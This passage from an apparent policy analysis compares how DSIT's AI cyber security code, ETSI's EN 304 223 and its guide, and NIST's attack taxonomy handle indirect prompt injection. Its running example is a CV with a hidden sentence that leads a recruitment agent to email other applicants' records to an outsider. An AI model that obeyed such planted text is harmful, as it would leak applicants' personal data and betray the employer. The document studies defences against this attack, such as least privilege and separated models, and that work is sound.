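The 2024 draft came closer because it required developers to list possible attack routes and gave the example of "indirect attacks", in which attackers poison data that the model might later use or receive. That describes the CV fairly well. DSIT moved the provision to the implementation guide so that the code would not be "too prescriptive".

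A related provision, 5.1.3-1.1, is firmer about timing and requires threat modelling and risk management to address any security risk that arises when someone introduces or updates a setting or configuration option. An employer that connects a scoring tool to email for the first time must consider the new risks before claiming conformity. The provision does not specify which attacks to consider.

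### What it means to withstand an attack

Provision 5.1.2-2 is the closest the standard comes to a rule against prompt injection. It requires developers and system operators to make their AI systems able to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. DSIT added it after a few respondents to the consultation suggested wording on system design. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs" so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. The hidden sentence in the CV fits that definition. The provision has none of the qualifiers, such as "appropriate", that soften Article 15 of the AI Act.

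How strict the provision is depends on the word "withstand", which ETSI does not define. If withstanding an attack means that the model ignores the injected text, nobody can conform. It could also mean that the attacker gains little from the attack, in which case the vendor can conform by restricting the agent to one applicant's record. This second reading is more plausible, because the provision applies to AI systems as a whole and 5.1.3-4 acknowledges that some risk will remain whatever the controls. A careless vendor might prefer an even weaker reading, in which "designed and implemented to withstand" describes the purpose of the work. It could then point to a phrase filter in its design documents and argue that it had built the system to resist attacks, even though one got through.

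Requirement 5.1.2-2 specifies no attacks for an assessor to try and no success rate to compare the results with, so Hall's description of the standard's requirements as "clear, testable" is hard to accept in this case. ETSI leaves evaluation methods to a separate specification.

The testing provisions do not settle the matter either. Developers must test every system they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test before deployment, but the standard does not specify which attacks to test. The 2024 draft recommended red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, or other adversarial testing. DSIT cut this back after some respondents objected to the level of detail, and noted that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. Provision 5.2.5-4.1 recommends checking that a model's outputs do not give operators or end-users "unintended influence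 over the system". This comes close to describing direct injection, where a user tries to override the developer's instructions. It does not cover the CV case, because the attacker is neither the operator nor, in any ordinary sense, a user.

### Permissions and separation

Provision 5.1.2-6 covers what an agent can do on other systems, although no provision mentions agents. Developers and system operators must grant an AI system only the permissions its functionality requires, and must assess the risk of those permissions. Like any limit tied to a system's tasks, this one allows broad access if the product is described broadly.

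Even with an honest description, an assessor applying the provision can miss the danger of combining permissions. The recruitment agent has to read CVs, update the database and send email to arrange interviews, so an assessor who checks each permission separately will find that the agent needs it. The attack succeeds because a single agent has all of these permissions while it reads a stranger's text. A good risk assessment would identify this danger, but the provision does not specify what the company must do about it.

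ETSI's provision also allows an agent's permissions to stay the same whatever the agent is reading. An agent processing an outsider's CV can keep its access to other applicants' records, provided that some part of its work needs that access. Under the rule of thumb that David C passes on, the agent would lose that access while it processes the CV.

The 2024 draft of this provision had two more sentences. One required the identities used by the AI system, such as the account the agent uses to query the database, to be limited in scope and privilege to the access required. Cutting this changed little, since the remaining text sets much the same limit. The other sentence called for fail-safes outside the AI system "if necessary". Though open-ended, it would have given an assessor grounds to ask what stops the agent when the model goes wrong. In its account of the changes, DSIT mentions the words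 it added to this provision but not the ones it removed.

Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires developers to "manage" the security risks of models with functions the system does not need, such as a model that handles several kinds of input when the system uses only one. If the recruitment agent receives CVs only as text, switching off the model's ability to read images closes one route for hidden instructions. But a developer could "manage" the risk by recording it and doing nothing more, so the wording counts as open. The provision covers functions of the model, so it is doubtful whether it applies to an unnecessary tool that a developer has connected to the model.

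Under provision 5.2.2-3 of the standard, developers must create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that ensure separation and least privilege. An assessor can check compliance from the configuration. However, the rule protects training data during development and does not apply to the recruitment agent once an employer starts using it. The phrase "least privilege" appears nowhere else in the standard.

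The draft's broader version required both developers and system operators to create segregated environments "to enforce sensitivity and threat boundaries". An applicant's CV and the company's database lie on opposite sides of such a boundary, so an assessor could have read the clause as requiring architectural separation in live systems. DSIT may not have intended to go that far, because the sub-provisions dealt with data storage, research and building models. DSIT says it made the change to avoid repetition and add clarity.

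DSIT also weakened the general clause on access control. The draft required developers and operators to "adopt appropriate access controls" for their models, data and interfaces. The final text requires them to evaluate their access control frameworks and "identify appropriate measures". Read literally, this wording would allow a company to identify a measure without introducing it.

Another provision, 5.2.1-4, requires developers and operators to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. Applicants' records are surely sensitive, although the provision's examples are training and test data. However, the agent's account is authorised to read the records. An assessor would find a breach by checking where the records end up, but not by checking the database's access log, which would show only valid queries.

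### Cost, disclosure and remaining risk

Under provision 5.1.3-1.3, system operators "shall apply controls" to the risks they have identified, but how far they must go depends on a range of considerations, including cost, and on their "corporate risk tolerance". The draft only recommended applying controls. DSIT's response confirms that respondents wanted a firmer verb, although it mixes up the clause numbers.

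The firmer verb has some effect, since an employer that judged hidden instructions a severe danger, recorded that finding and launched the agent with no controls would not conform. But it could conform with a cheap phrase filter if its managers tolerated high risk. Any security manager weighs cost, and a baseline standard has to be affordable for small firms, but here the applicants bear much of the harm from a leak, while the employer sets the level of protection by its own tolerance for risk. Article 9 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires the provider to address risks to people's fundamental rights.

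Provision 5.1.3-2 suits prompt injection better than any other clause does, though perhaps by accident. It requires developers to tell system operators about security threats they identify but cannot resolve, so that operators can include those threats in their own threat models. Operators must in turn tell end-users. Since no known defence reliably stops prompt injection, a vendor of language-model agents will nearly always have at least one such threat to report. The duty is a process requirement, but an assessor can check compliance by asking to see the notice.

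An employer that learned from the vendor's notice that a CV can redirect the agent might limit the agent's database account. But ETSI only recommends that the notice describe the risks, their potential impact and what to do about them, so its usefulness depends on what the vendor includes. A vendor that left prompt injection out of its threat model would also not have identified it as a threat to report.

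The information goes only to end-users, who are the recruiters in this example. The provision gives applicants no right to it, although their records are at risk. The standard has a category called "affected entities", but despite the name, it defines them as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or their decisions. Provision 5.1.3-2 does not mention them.

Provision 5.1.3-4 recommends that developers and operators continuously monitor their infrastructure according to their risk appetite. It adds that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls, presumably meaning higher than in ordinary software, though the standard does not specify. The quoted statement imposes no duty and is mainly useful for interpreting other provisions, such as the one on withstanding attacks. Provision 5.1.2-1 is the closest ETSI comes to David C's advice that some tasks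 may not suit a language model. It requires a documented assessment of security risks and mitigation strategies as part of deciding whether to create an AI system, but does not identify any result that should stop the project.

### Input checks and logs

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires developers, operators and data custodians, who control the data a system uses, to apply "checks and sanitisation to data and inputs". ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data or inputs to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. The duty applies "when designing the model" and when developers revise the model in response to feedback or continuous learning. On that reading, the employer would not have to clean a CV that arrives during routine use before the agent reads it. An assessor might reply that "inputs" would add little to "data" if the clause covered only the design stage, and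 the wording leaves this unclear.

A broader reading would still give limited protection. A program can strip out white text on a white background, but an attacker can put the same request in visible type within a paragraph about work experience. Removing malicious content from ordinary language requires a filter that can recognise it, and the filters that attempt this fail in the ways David C describes.

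Provision 5.4.2-1, one of the standard's clearer duties, requires system operators to log "system and user actions" to support compliance, investigations and repairs. If the employer treats the agent's tool calls as system actions, as it should, the log will show a query for two hundred records followed by an email to an outside address, but only after the email has been sent. Provision 5.4.2-2 only recommends analysing logs for anomalies or security breaches, so nobody may read the entry until an applicant complains.

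The draft had recommended logging all inputs and outputs. DSIT changed the phrase because it had confused some respondents, and turned the recommendation into a requirement. The new duty is stronger but covers less, because a log of actions records what the agent did but not the hidden sentence that made it do so. An investigator would have to go back through the CVs to find that sentence.

### Human oversight in place of other safeguards

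Provision 5.1.4-1 recommends that developers and operators build in capabilities for human oversight. Where human oversight "is a risk control", Provision 5.1.4-3 requires them to design, develop, verify and maintain technical measures that reduce the risk through that oversight. If the employer's risk assessment relies on a recruiter to approve every email the agent sends, the employer has to build an approval step and check that it works. Telling recruiters to monitor the agent would not be enough. An employer that never listed oversight as a control would have no such duty.

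Both provisions came after DSIT rewrote a stricter draft clause, which required developers and operators to provide "effective safeguards around model outputs through non-AI components and processes", with trained human oversight as one option. Such safeguards include a fixed email template and a program that blocks messages containing other applicants' data. Neither depends on the model recognising an attack or on a recruiter staying alert while checking messages all day. "Effective" was vague, but the clause ruled out systems whose only defence was the model itself.

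DSIT says it rewrote this part of the code because some respondents had misunderstood what it was about and others thought the requirements too burdensome. The rewritten code kept human oversight, as a recommendation, and dropped the general duty to put safeguards outside the AI.

The NCSC has since given much the same advice as the deleted clause. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, presents steps against the attack as "aligned to" TS 104 223. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, these include safeguards outside the language model that constrain what the system can do. The advice is compatible with the ETSI texts, and a company could cite it to explain how its system withstands attacks. But a company that ignored it could still claim conformity, because the sentence that would have required such safeguards was dropped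 during the consultation.

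## Official guides to the UK and ETSI provisions

DSIT kept its code of practice general and left the detail to a separate guide. In the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, John Sotiropoulos goes through the code provision by provision and suggests ways to meet each one. He is a security architect at the software company Kainos and one of the presenters of OWASP's list for agents. DSIT, the NCSC and Britain's data protection regulator reviewed the guide before it went to ETSI, according to the NCSC's slides, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. The guide became ETSI's technical report TR 104 128, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

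Both guides apply their suggestions to the same four invented cases: a chatbot built on another company's language model, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own model, and a small organisation that develops a model for legal work and releases it openly. The chatbot most resembles the recruitment agent, and in several examples it is explicitly a hiring chatbot. The examples for the two model makers are less detailed, and many only refer the reader to another example. Those that deal with hostile text mostly concern jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to ignore its safety training.

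### Where prompt injection appears

The standard names prompt injection only in its introduction. In the guide, ETSI names it under more than a dozen provisions and defines it as an attacker "using prompts that produce unintended or harmful outputs". This definition fits a chatbot user better than a job applicant submitting a CV. But ETSI also counts context for the desired output as part of a prompt, so a CV can be part of one. The guide uses "indirect prompt injection" several times without defining it.

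The table shows what ETSI suggests for the chatbot, and what kind of requirement each suggestion would be if it were binding.

| Provision | Suggestion for the chatbot | Kind | Names prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2, withstanding attacks | Model the threats, validate inputs, test each control | Process, with a loose design | Yes |
| 5.1.2-6, permissions | Least-privilege access for each connected service; ask a specialist what harm the full set could do | Loose design plus process | No |
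| 5.1.3-1, threat modelling | Map threats and data flows, including unused functions | Process | No |
| 5.1.3-1.2, superfluous functions | Block speech or other functions that a text chatbot does not use | Design | No |
| 5.1.3-1.3, controls and cost | Rate indirect injection "High" in recruitment | Process | Yes |
| 5.1.3-2, unresolved threats | Warn operators, who can add PDF checks and reviews | Process | Yes |
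| 5.1.4-1, oversight | Human approval before high-risk actions | Design | No |
| 5.2.1-4.1, input checks | Sanitise user prompts | Process | Yes |
| 5.2.5-1, testing | Try indirect injection through uploaded PDFs | Process | Yes |

The term "prompt injection" appears in the document alongside filters, warnings, ratings and tests, but not in the passages on permissions, unused functions and human approval, which contain the most useful designs. A developer who searched for the term would find advice on cleaning inputs but miss advice on limiting what the agent can do.

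### Withstanding attacks and checking inputs

Provision 5.1.2-2 does not define "withstand". The UK guide supports the reading that a system withstands an attack if little harm follows. Sotiropoulos writes that organisations may not always prevent breaches, so defence in depth (several layers of protection) requires "assuming and handling some level of compromise". ETSI softened this to "planning for and responding to compromise". A designer who assumes that a prompt injection in a CV will succeed has a reason to limit the agent's access before launch, while one who only plans a response might write an incident procedure and leave the access unchanged.

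Under the same provision, ETSI suggests that teams model threats during design, choose standard security controls and link each control to a test that it works. For the chatbot, it recommends "input validation to prevent prompt injection attacks". In ordinary software, input validation means checking that an entry has the expected form, such as a date in a date field. A CV has no such form, since a genuine one can contain almost any sentence. David C also thinks no filter can fully prevent these attacks, and ETSI's advice on input checks uses a more cautious phrase than "prevent", which is "reduce the risk".

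That advice clarifies provision 5.2.1-4.1, which requires checks "when designing the model" and may not cover a CV that arrives during routine use. ETSI includes "runtime inputs" alongside training data, so on ETSI's reading the employer should check the CV too. But the chatbot example mentions only "incoming user prompts", whereas in the CV attack the user is a recruiter making an innocent request and the malicious text is in the attachment.

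ETSI does mention attachments elsewhere. If a developer warns that a summarising chatbot may be vulnerable to indirect injection, the operator can introduce "PDF checks and reviews", though ETSI does not specify what the checks should look for. In another example, a hiring chatbot stops accepting Word documents and takes only PDFs, "to avoid certain type of attacks". This may help against malicious Word files, but it would not stop instructions hidden in a PDF.

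The advice on testing is much more precise. ETSI suggests testing the chatbot for indirect injection through PDF uploads before release, and including the same attack in the annual penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. When the company moves to a major new version of the model, automated tests should confirm that the guardrails still work. An employer that followed this advice would probably discover that a CV can redirect its agent. ETSI sets no pass mark, so the employer would have to decide how many successful attacks are too many.

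### Permissions

In his comments on permissions, Sotiropoulos describes the danger without naming prompt injection. He writes that an agentic system's actions are not fully predictable and that an attacker may coerce them, so "extreme care must be taken" when giving the system accounts or other access. ETSI kept the point about coercion but cut the call for extreme care. Its drafting rules ban the word "must", but it could have kept the call by changing "must" to "should".

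ETSI's main suggestion is least privilege, a phrase the standard itself uses only for development environments. ETSI recommends "granular least-privilege access policies" for the services the chatbot connects to, along with data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose requires. For the recruitment agent, a granular policy could limit access to one applicant's record at a time. ETSI does not specify how fine the limits should be, so a company could also call a policy granular if it only separated reading the database from editing it.

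The guide also helps with a weakness in provision 5.1.2-6, under which an assessor could approve each permission separately and miss the danger of combining them. ETSI suggests examining what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order or for unintended purposes. The risk assessment should cover "all possible model states", which would include a model following an applicant's instructions.

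ETSI adds an exercise in which the developer lists every proposed connection and permission, then asks a security specialist what harm he or she could do with them. A specialist who saw read access to all applicants' records alongside permission to email any address would immediately see that the records could be leaked. David C later proposed a very similar test, in which the designer imagines an attacker with direct access to the tools. However, ETSI's question covers harm to the organisation but not to the applicants, and the guide does not specify what the developer should change in response.

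For the company that sells access to its own model, ETSI suggests testing how plugins and connected tools behave together, for example whether they could expose confidential data, run system commands or send misleading emails. This is useful because the company cannot know which tools a customer will combine. But ETSI is again suggesting a test, and the customer still chooses the permissions.

### Threat modelling

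The 2024 draft of the UK code gave "indirect attacks" as an example of a route that developers should consider. DSIT moved that provision to the guide, but neither guide's passage on threat modelling includes the example. ETSI instead suggests that teams record the likelihood and severity of each threat and choose mitigations from published catalogues. It recommends those of OWASP and of MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI. A team that consulted OWASP's list for language-model applications would find prompt injection at the top.

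Mapping data flows, as suggested, would help even a team that had never heard of the attack, because the map would show that text from strangers enters the recruitment agent and that applicants' records can leave by email. ETSI also suggests a formal review of the threat model before each major deployment, but considers that this does not apply to small organisations and offers them reusable templates instead.

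ETSI's advice on priorities rates indirect prompt injection "High" for a chatbot used in recruitment and "Low" for one that summarises internal documentation. An employer that uses a recruitment chatbot therefore has little excuse for leaving the attack out of its risk analysis. The low rating is harder to defend as a general rule, because an internal file can contain text that an employee copied from a supplier's email, and the danger also depends on what the chatbot can do after reading it. Neither rating leads to a particular control, and under provision 5.1.3-1.3 the employer still weighs the cost against its own tolerance for risk.

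### Human oversight and logs

ETSI matches the form of oversight to the harm an action could cause. When a chatbot schedules appointments or orders office supplies, the impact is low to moderate, so a person can cancel the action afterwards. When it offers customers personalised packages, the legal and reputational risks are high, so an operator reviews and approves each package before release. The same distinction would work well for the recruitment agent, since a recruiter can correct its scores later but needs to approve its emails before they go out.

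ETSI recommends approval interfaces that encourage rigorous assessment and do not train people to "simply click an approve button", because an approval step only helps if people read what they approve.

Some of the other examples would do little against the CV attack. For the hiring chatbot, ETSI suggests regularly reviewing a sample of candidates the system flagged as unsuitable. This could uncover unfair rejections, but an applicant who used a hidden sentence to get a high score would never be in the sample. For a chatbot that makes triage decisions, ETSI suggests showing reviewers a summary of its reasoning. If the model writes that summary after reading a malicious CV, the attacker may influence what the reviewer sees.

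The guide does not bring back the draft code's general call for safeguards built from non-AI components. Some of the guide's guardrails could still be ordinary programs, such as one that flags sensitive information in a model's output for human review. A program that blocked an email containing such information would be safer, since it would not depend on a reviewer noticing the flag.

ETSI recommends that chatbot operators log details such as times and session numbers, but avoid logging full prompts or responses unless they anonymise them or need them for troubleshooting. An employer that followed this advice would hold less personal data but would find it harder to work out which CV had redirected its agent.

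### Optional advice and an unfinished test

A developer can ignore all the guide's suggestions and still claim conformity with the standard. ETSI states in the guide that other solutions can meet the provisions, and the list of defined verbs at the front omits "shall". Many of the measures are phrased as commands, such as "Test" or "Restrict", but they create no requirements because the document is informative. An assessor would have no provision to cite for rejecting a system only because its developer had skipped the exercise with the security specialist.

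The guide can still have practical effects. ETSI intends it to inform test plans and future specifications for certification. A buyer can copy a measure into a contract, making it binding on the supplier. A vendor whose hiring agent leaked records would have trouble calling the attack unforeseeable, because ETSI had rated it "High" for recruitment and suggested a test for it.

Neither guide explains how to check conformity. Sotiropoulos notes that standards bodies have a separate process for writing a conformity assessment specification, which accompanies the standard and the guide. For EN 304 223, that document is TS 104 216, which techUK described in January 2026 as "currently in development". It is still unclear what TS 104 216 will require assessors to check under provisions 5.1.2-2 and 5.1.2-6.

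The document could have assessors check each provision in different ways. Under 5.1.2-2, it could require them to attack the system with a set collection of injections, or only to ask for the design documents and the vendor's own test results. Under 5.1.2-6, an assessor could easily confirm that a list of permissions and a risk assessment exist, but would find it harder to decide whether a recruitment agent needs every applicant's record.

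ETSI suggests a test for every control, which would give assessors a starting point, since they could ask to see each control, its test and the result. This would expose an agent whose only protection was a phrase filter, although the assessor would still need a rule for deciding whether that agent fails. In the meantime, ETSI recommends that companies ask their suppliers for evidence of compliance with TS 104 223. Without a common method of assessment, each supplier can largely decide what evidence to provide.

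Further ETSI guidance may not fill the gap. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* mentions a planned report, TR 104 159, on the risks of generative AI. In the presentation *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, Cadzow (2025), who chairs ETSI's committee on AI security, lists a project on harm from generative AI that covers deepfakes, spam, disinformation and malicious code. If this is the same project, as seems likely, the report is more about what people do with a model's output than about attacks on agents.

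### Cutting privileges when an agent reads a stranger's text

In the NCSC's December 2025 article, David C defines prompt injection as a mistake by developers, who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. ETSI's guide defines it in terms of the attacker's prompt, which makes a filter look like the natural remedy. Under David C's definition, a developer who adds a filter but still trusts the response has not corrected the mistake.

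Developers should design systems that limit the effect of compromised outputs, because prompt injection has no reliable fix like the one for SQL injection, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*. The advice includes a rule of thumb, passed on by David C, that an agent's privileges should be cut once it reads untrusted content. But the NCSC says in its slides that it is not a regulator, so companies are not obliged to follow the rule.

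ETSI's guide contains no such measure. In its one example of a chatbot losing a privilege, the operator disables email after a prompt injection attack has abused it, by which time the records could already be gone. ETSI includes the example to show how to notify users of a security update. Cadzow comes closer to the NCSC's rule when he lists "least persistence and least privilege models" among the foundations of AI security. He does not define least persistence, but it presumably means that access should last no longer than necessary.

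We can only infer why the provisions lack such a rule. Timing is part of the reason, since ETSI adopted the standard in the same month that the NCSC published its article, and the provisions' wording dates from January 2025. But the danger was already familiar. Sotiropoulos had written about attackers coercing agents, and the 2024 draft had called for fail-safes outside the AI system.

The standard's breadth is another likely reason, because a rule about untrusted text would have little relevance to a fraud detector that reads only transaction data. But ETSI could have limited such a rule to systems that read content from outsiders, just as it limited Provision 5.2.2-2 to developers who offer outside customers an API (a connection through which other software can use the model).

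Such a rule would also be hard to draft. If the recruitment agent loses its email access when it opens a CV, another component has to send the interview invitation. The drafters would have to decide when the agent gets its access back, and whether a note it copied from the CV into the database still counts as the applicant's text. DSIT had already declined to add sub-provisions because it wanted to avoid a prescriptive code, so it was unlikely to settle such detailed questions.

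ETSI can still add an example to its guide without reopening the standard. In the passage on permissions, it could suggest that a hiring chatbot lose access to other applicants' records and to free-text email while it processes a CV. The suggestion would be optional, like everything else in the guide, but developers would find it where they look when deciding what their agent may do.

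## NIST: a taxonomy of attacks and the move towards controls

ETSI's guide has no example of an agent that loses privileges when it reads a stranger's text. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (AI 100-2 E2025) names two designs with a similar effect, in one sentence about what designers "may" do. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the taxonomy as a reference work, so nobody can conform to it or breach it. NIST has since started to turn it into security controls that an organisation can adopt and an auditor can check, but it plans to publish the controls for agents last.

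### A vocabulary without duties

The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and it gives each attack an identifier. Indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015, and Vassilev and colleagues list it under three goals: making a system unavailable, corrupting what it does and compromising privacy. The CV attack fits easily into this scheme. An entry under privacy, "Compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039), covers attacks that make a system leak private information from the resources it can access.

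The AI Act would have benefited from this precision, since its list of attacks has no obvious place for a doctored CV. A buyer could write NISTAML.015 into a contract to identify exactly which attack the vendor has to address, but the identifier doesn't specify what the vendor has to do about it.

The taxonomy's content "reflects recommended practices" but, according to a footnote, creates no legal requirement or defence. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendations on how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. In section 4.2.5 they also leave aside how organisations should decide whether to develop or use AI systems, given the attacks and the limits of the defences. An employer deciding whether to give its recruitment agent access to every applicant's record will find no answer there. ETSI's standard at least requires a documented risk assessment before the project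 starts.

In section 4.2.5, Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that no detector built on a model can prevent every impermissible output. They cite another that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack. They still consider testing worthwhile, since it can rule out many attacks and make others harder to carry out. But organisations that entrust models with high-stakes tasks "may need to consider" further measures, which are not specified in the section.

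### The edition that ETSI cites

ETSI's EN 304 223 still refers to the taxonomy's 2023 edition, which NIST published in January 2024. The 2025 edition had been out for more than eight months when ETSI adopted the standard, and the two editions differ considerably on prompt injection.

In the older edition, Vassilev and colleagues describe indirect injection mainly as a problem of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. They list four defences: training with human feedback, filtering instructions out of retrieved text, using a language model as a moderator, and looking for unusual patterns in the model's internal calculations. None of these limits what a model can do once an injection succeeds. They conclude that no "comprehensive or foolproof solution" exists and that these defences need more research.

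In a later passage on chatbots, the older edition comes closest to proposing a safeguard outside the model. Vassilev and colleagues write that the theoretical limits on censoring language models call for other means, such as "controlled model gateways and other cybersecurity mechanisms", but they do not explain what a gateway should control.

| Subject | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
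| Main setting for indirect injection | Retrieval of documents | Retrieval of documents and agents |
| Training | Human feedback, to improve behaviour in general | Models trained for one task; models trained to rank instructions by source |
| Detection | A language model as moderator; unusual internal patterns | Dedicated detectors, many of them language models |
| Input processing | Filtering out instructions | Filtering, marking untrusted text, telling the model to ignore instructions in it |
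| Limits on a fooled model | None listed for this attack | Several models with different permissions; well-defined interfaces |
| Agents | No section | A short section |

A developer who follows ETSI's reference will find the left-hand list. The standard doesn't direct readers to the newer edition, though a competent team would probably find it, since both editions are free to download.

### Training, detection and input processing

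Section 3.4.4 of the 2025 edition covers defences against indirect injection. Vassilev and colleagues begin with two approaches to training. One is to train a model for a single task. A model that has only learned to score CVs has had little practice in following other requests, so a sentence asking for applicants' records may have no effect on it. Single-task training doesn't suit an agent that has to handle varied requests from recruiters. The other is to train the model to follow a hierarchy of trust, with the developer's instructions at the top and retrieved text near the bottom. The hidden sentence claims to come from the hiring manager but arrives in a CV, so the model should give it little weight, though this is only a learned tendency.

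The next defence is detection, in which a separate program, often itself a language model, reads the input and flags likely injections. In their section on direct injection, Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can target the detector too, and that it may fail in the same cases as the model it monitors. If a vendor builds its detector and its agent on similar models, an injection that works against one is more likely to work against the other, so the detector adds less protection than it seems to.

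The last group is input processing. The application can filter instructions out of third-party text, mark that text so that the model can distinguish it from trusted text (called spotlighting), or tell the model to ignore any instructions in it. Filtering is awkward for CVs because honest applicants also write instructions, such as "please do not contact my current employer". A filter strict enough to catch every attack would also delete that request.

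Vassilev and colleagues do not rank these measures or give success rates for them, so a vendor can pick any measure from section 3.4.4 and, without showing that it works, truthfully say that NIST lists it. They explain elsewhere that new defences often look powerful at first and then fail against attacks their inventors had not foreseen, and they want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it.

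### Two designs in one sentence

Near the end of section 3.4.4, Vassilev and colleagues describe a different approach. Because current measures "do not offer full protection against all attacker techniques", designers may build systems on the assumption that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted input. They give two examples without explaining either: using several language models with different permissions, and letting models interact with untrustworthy sources only through well-defined interfaces.

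The recruitment agent could use two models. The first receives the CV and the job description but has no tools. It returns a score and a summary, which ordinary software stores. The software gives the second model the score and a label, "summary 1", instead of the summary itself. The second model, which can use the database and email, issues commands to save the score and send summary 1 to the recruiter. The software inserts the summary's text just before the message goes out.

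With architectural separation, the hidden sentence still reaches the first model, which may well follow it, but that model cannot query the database or send anything. The second model can do both, but it never receives the sentence.

The protection depends on what passes between the models. If the second model reads the first model's summary, the first can copy the attacker's request into it, and the second may then carry the request out. Vassilev and colleagues mention giving the models different permissions, but not restricting what passes between them. A company could therefore build a system with this weakness and still match NIST's description.

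The second design, which resembles a parameterised query, deals with that weakness. The company defines a form with fixed fields, such as years of experience as a number from 0 to 60 and the highest qualification from a list of eight. A program or a separate model without tools fills in the form from the CV, and ordinary software rejects any value that does not fit its field. The agent receives the form instead of the CV's text, so the hidden sentence, which is neither a number nor a qualification, does not reach it.

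The form has no place for an unusual career or a good explanation of a gap in employment. Some fields also have to hold free text. An applicant's name can't come from a list, and a 500-character name field is long enough to hold an instruction. In both designs, a hidden sentence can still inflate the applicant's score or add ten years of experience.

Because the sentence uses "may", it describes an option, and the two designs are only examples of that option. If it used "shall", it would contain design requirements that an assessor could check largely from the configuration. It is still more specific than Article 15 of the AI Act or any ETSI provision on running systems, because it identifies the key feature, which is that the model that reads untrusted text has different powers from the one that acts. A drafter who wanted a binding rule could start from this sentence and add a limit on what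 the first model may pass to the second.

### Assuming that the model will misbehave

Vassilev and colleagues use stronger language in section 3.3.3, on direct injection, where they describe designing systems on the assumption that a model "can and will produce malicious output if it is exposed to malicious actors". Deployers can assume that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it, and that a model able to take undesirable actions may take them. An employer that did so would treat every record its agent can open as one an attacker can obtain. David C's worst-case test for tools leads to much the same result.

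This too is something deployers "can" do, and its placement makes it less useful. A reader who looks up indirect injection learns that attacks are "possible", while "can and will" appears a few pages earlier, among defences against hostile users. Several of those defences, such as vetting and banning users, do little against indirect injection. Vassilev and colleagues note that many defences against direct injection can be adapted to indirect injection, but do not specify which.

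According to Section 3.3.3, test results can also inform "trust and affordance decisions", where affordances are the things a system is able to do. An employer whose agent obeyed five hidden sentences out of a hundred could take away its email access. A good result is a weak reason to give an agent more access, because tests may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can achieve, as Vassilev and colleagues point out.

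Section 3.5, on agents, is only two paragraphs long. Vassilev and colleagues explain that agents inherit the weaknesses of the models they run on, and that tools make the consequences worse because an attacker can use them to run code or extract data. They describe research on agent security as "still in its early stages" and refer to others' proposals without describing them. The section does not mention permissions or human approval.

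A new edition will probably cover attacks on agents in much more detail. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to a bulletin from NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and the defences against them, and indexes those attacks separately. Its stated purpose is still to provide a common language that can "inform other standards and future practice guides", so it is unlikely to impose duties.

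The draft uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what earlier editions called AI, but only the name has changed. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal departments and agencies to replace the older term, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Older publications keep their original wording.

### From the taxonomy to a catalogue of controls

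SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are numbered measures such as AC-06, "Least Privilege". US federal agencies must draw on it for their own systems, and other organisations can adopt it voluntarily. A control from this catalogue can therefore carry much more weight than a sentence in the taxonomy.

NIST is preparing overlays of the catalogue for AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a selection of controls for a particular kind of system, with guidance on how to apply them. The project began publicly with a concept paper in August 2025 and covers five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST staff match the attacks in the taxonomy to controls in the catalogue. They assume that an organisation already has the catalogue's standard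 controls for moderate-impact systems, then adapt the controls to each use.

NIST (2026) issued the first detailed wording in January 2026, in an annotated outline for a workshop. The outline covers predictive AI, meaning systems that classify things or forecast outcomes. One of its two use cases closely resembles the recruitment agent, in which a model scans CVs, predicts how well candidates will do and automates the first round of screening. But this model has no tools, so a doctored CV could distort a score but could not make the model email anyone's records.

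The outline mentions agents under least privilege and gives some idea of how NIST might write about access and untrusted input, but it is not a draft for agents. The labels in the table show what kind of clause each entry would be if an organisation adopted it.

| Control | Wording in the outline | Kind of clause | Effect on the CV attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | The organisation "identifies and authorizes the minimum set of access rights" needed for assigned functions; applies to AI agents | Loose design requirement | Limits the damage only if the company defines the agent's functions narrowly |
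| SI-03(08), Detect Unauthorized Commands | Software that takes in data should "parse input to ensure that system level commands are not being submitted" | Loose design recommendation | Little, because the hidden sentence is ordinary English |
| SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | Protections "are needed to prevent the exfiltration of information" useful for privacy attacks on data and models | Outcome requirement | Little as explained, because the concern is with models and training data |
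| SI-10(05), Restrict Inputs to Trusted Sources and Approved Formats | Title only | Design requirement, judging by the title | A company can restrict formats, but CVs come from strangers |
| SC-39, Process Isolation | Title only | Design requirement, judging by the title | Could support separation, depending on the text |

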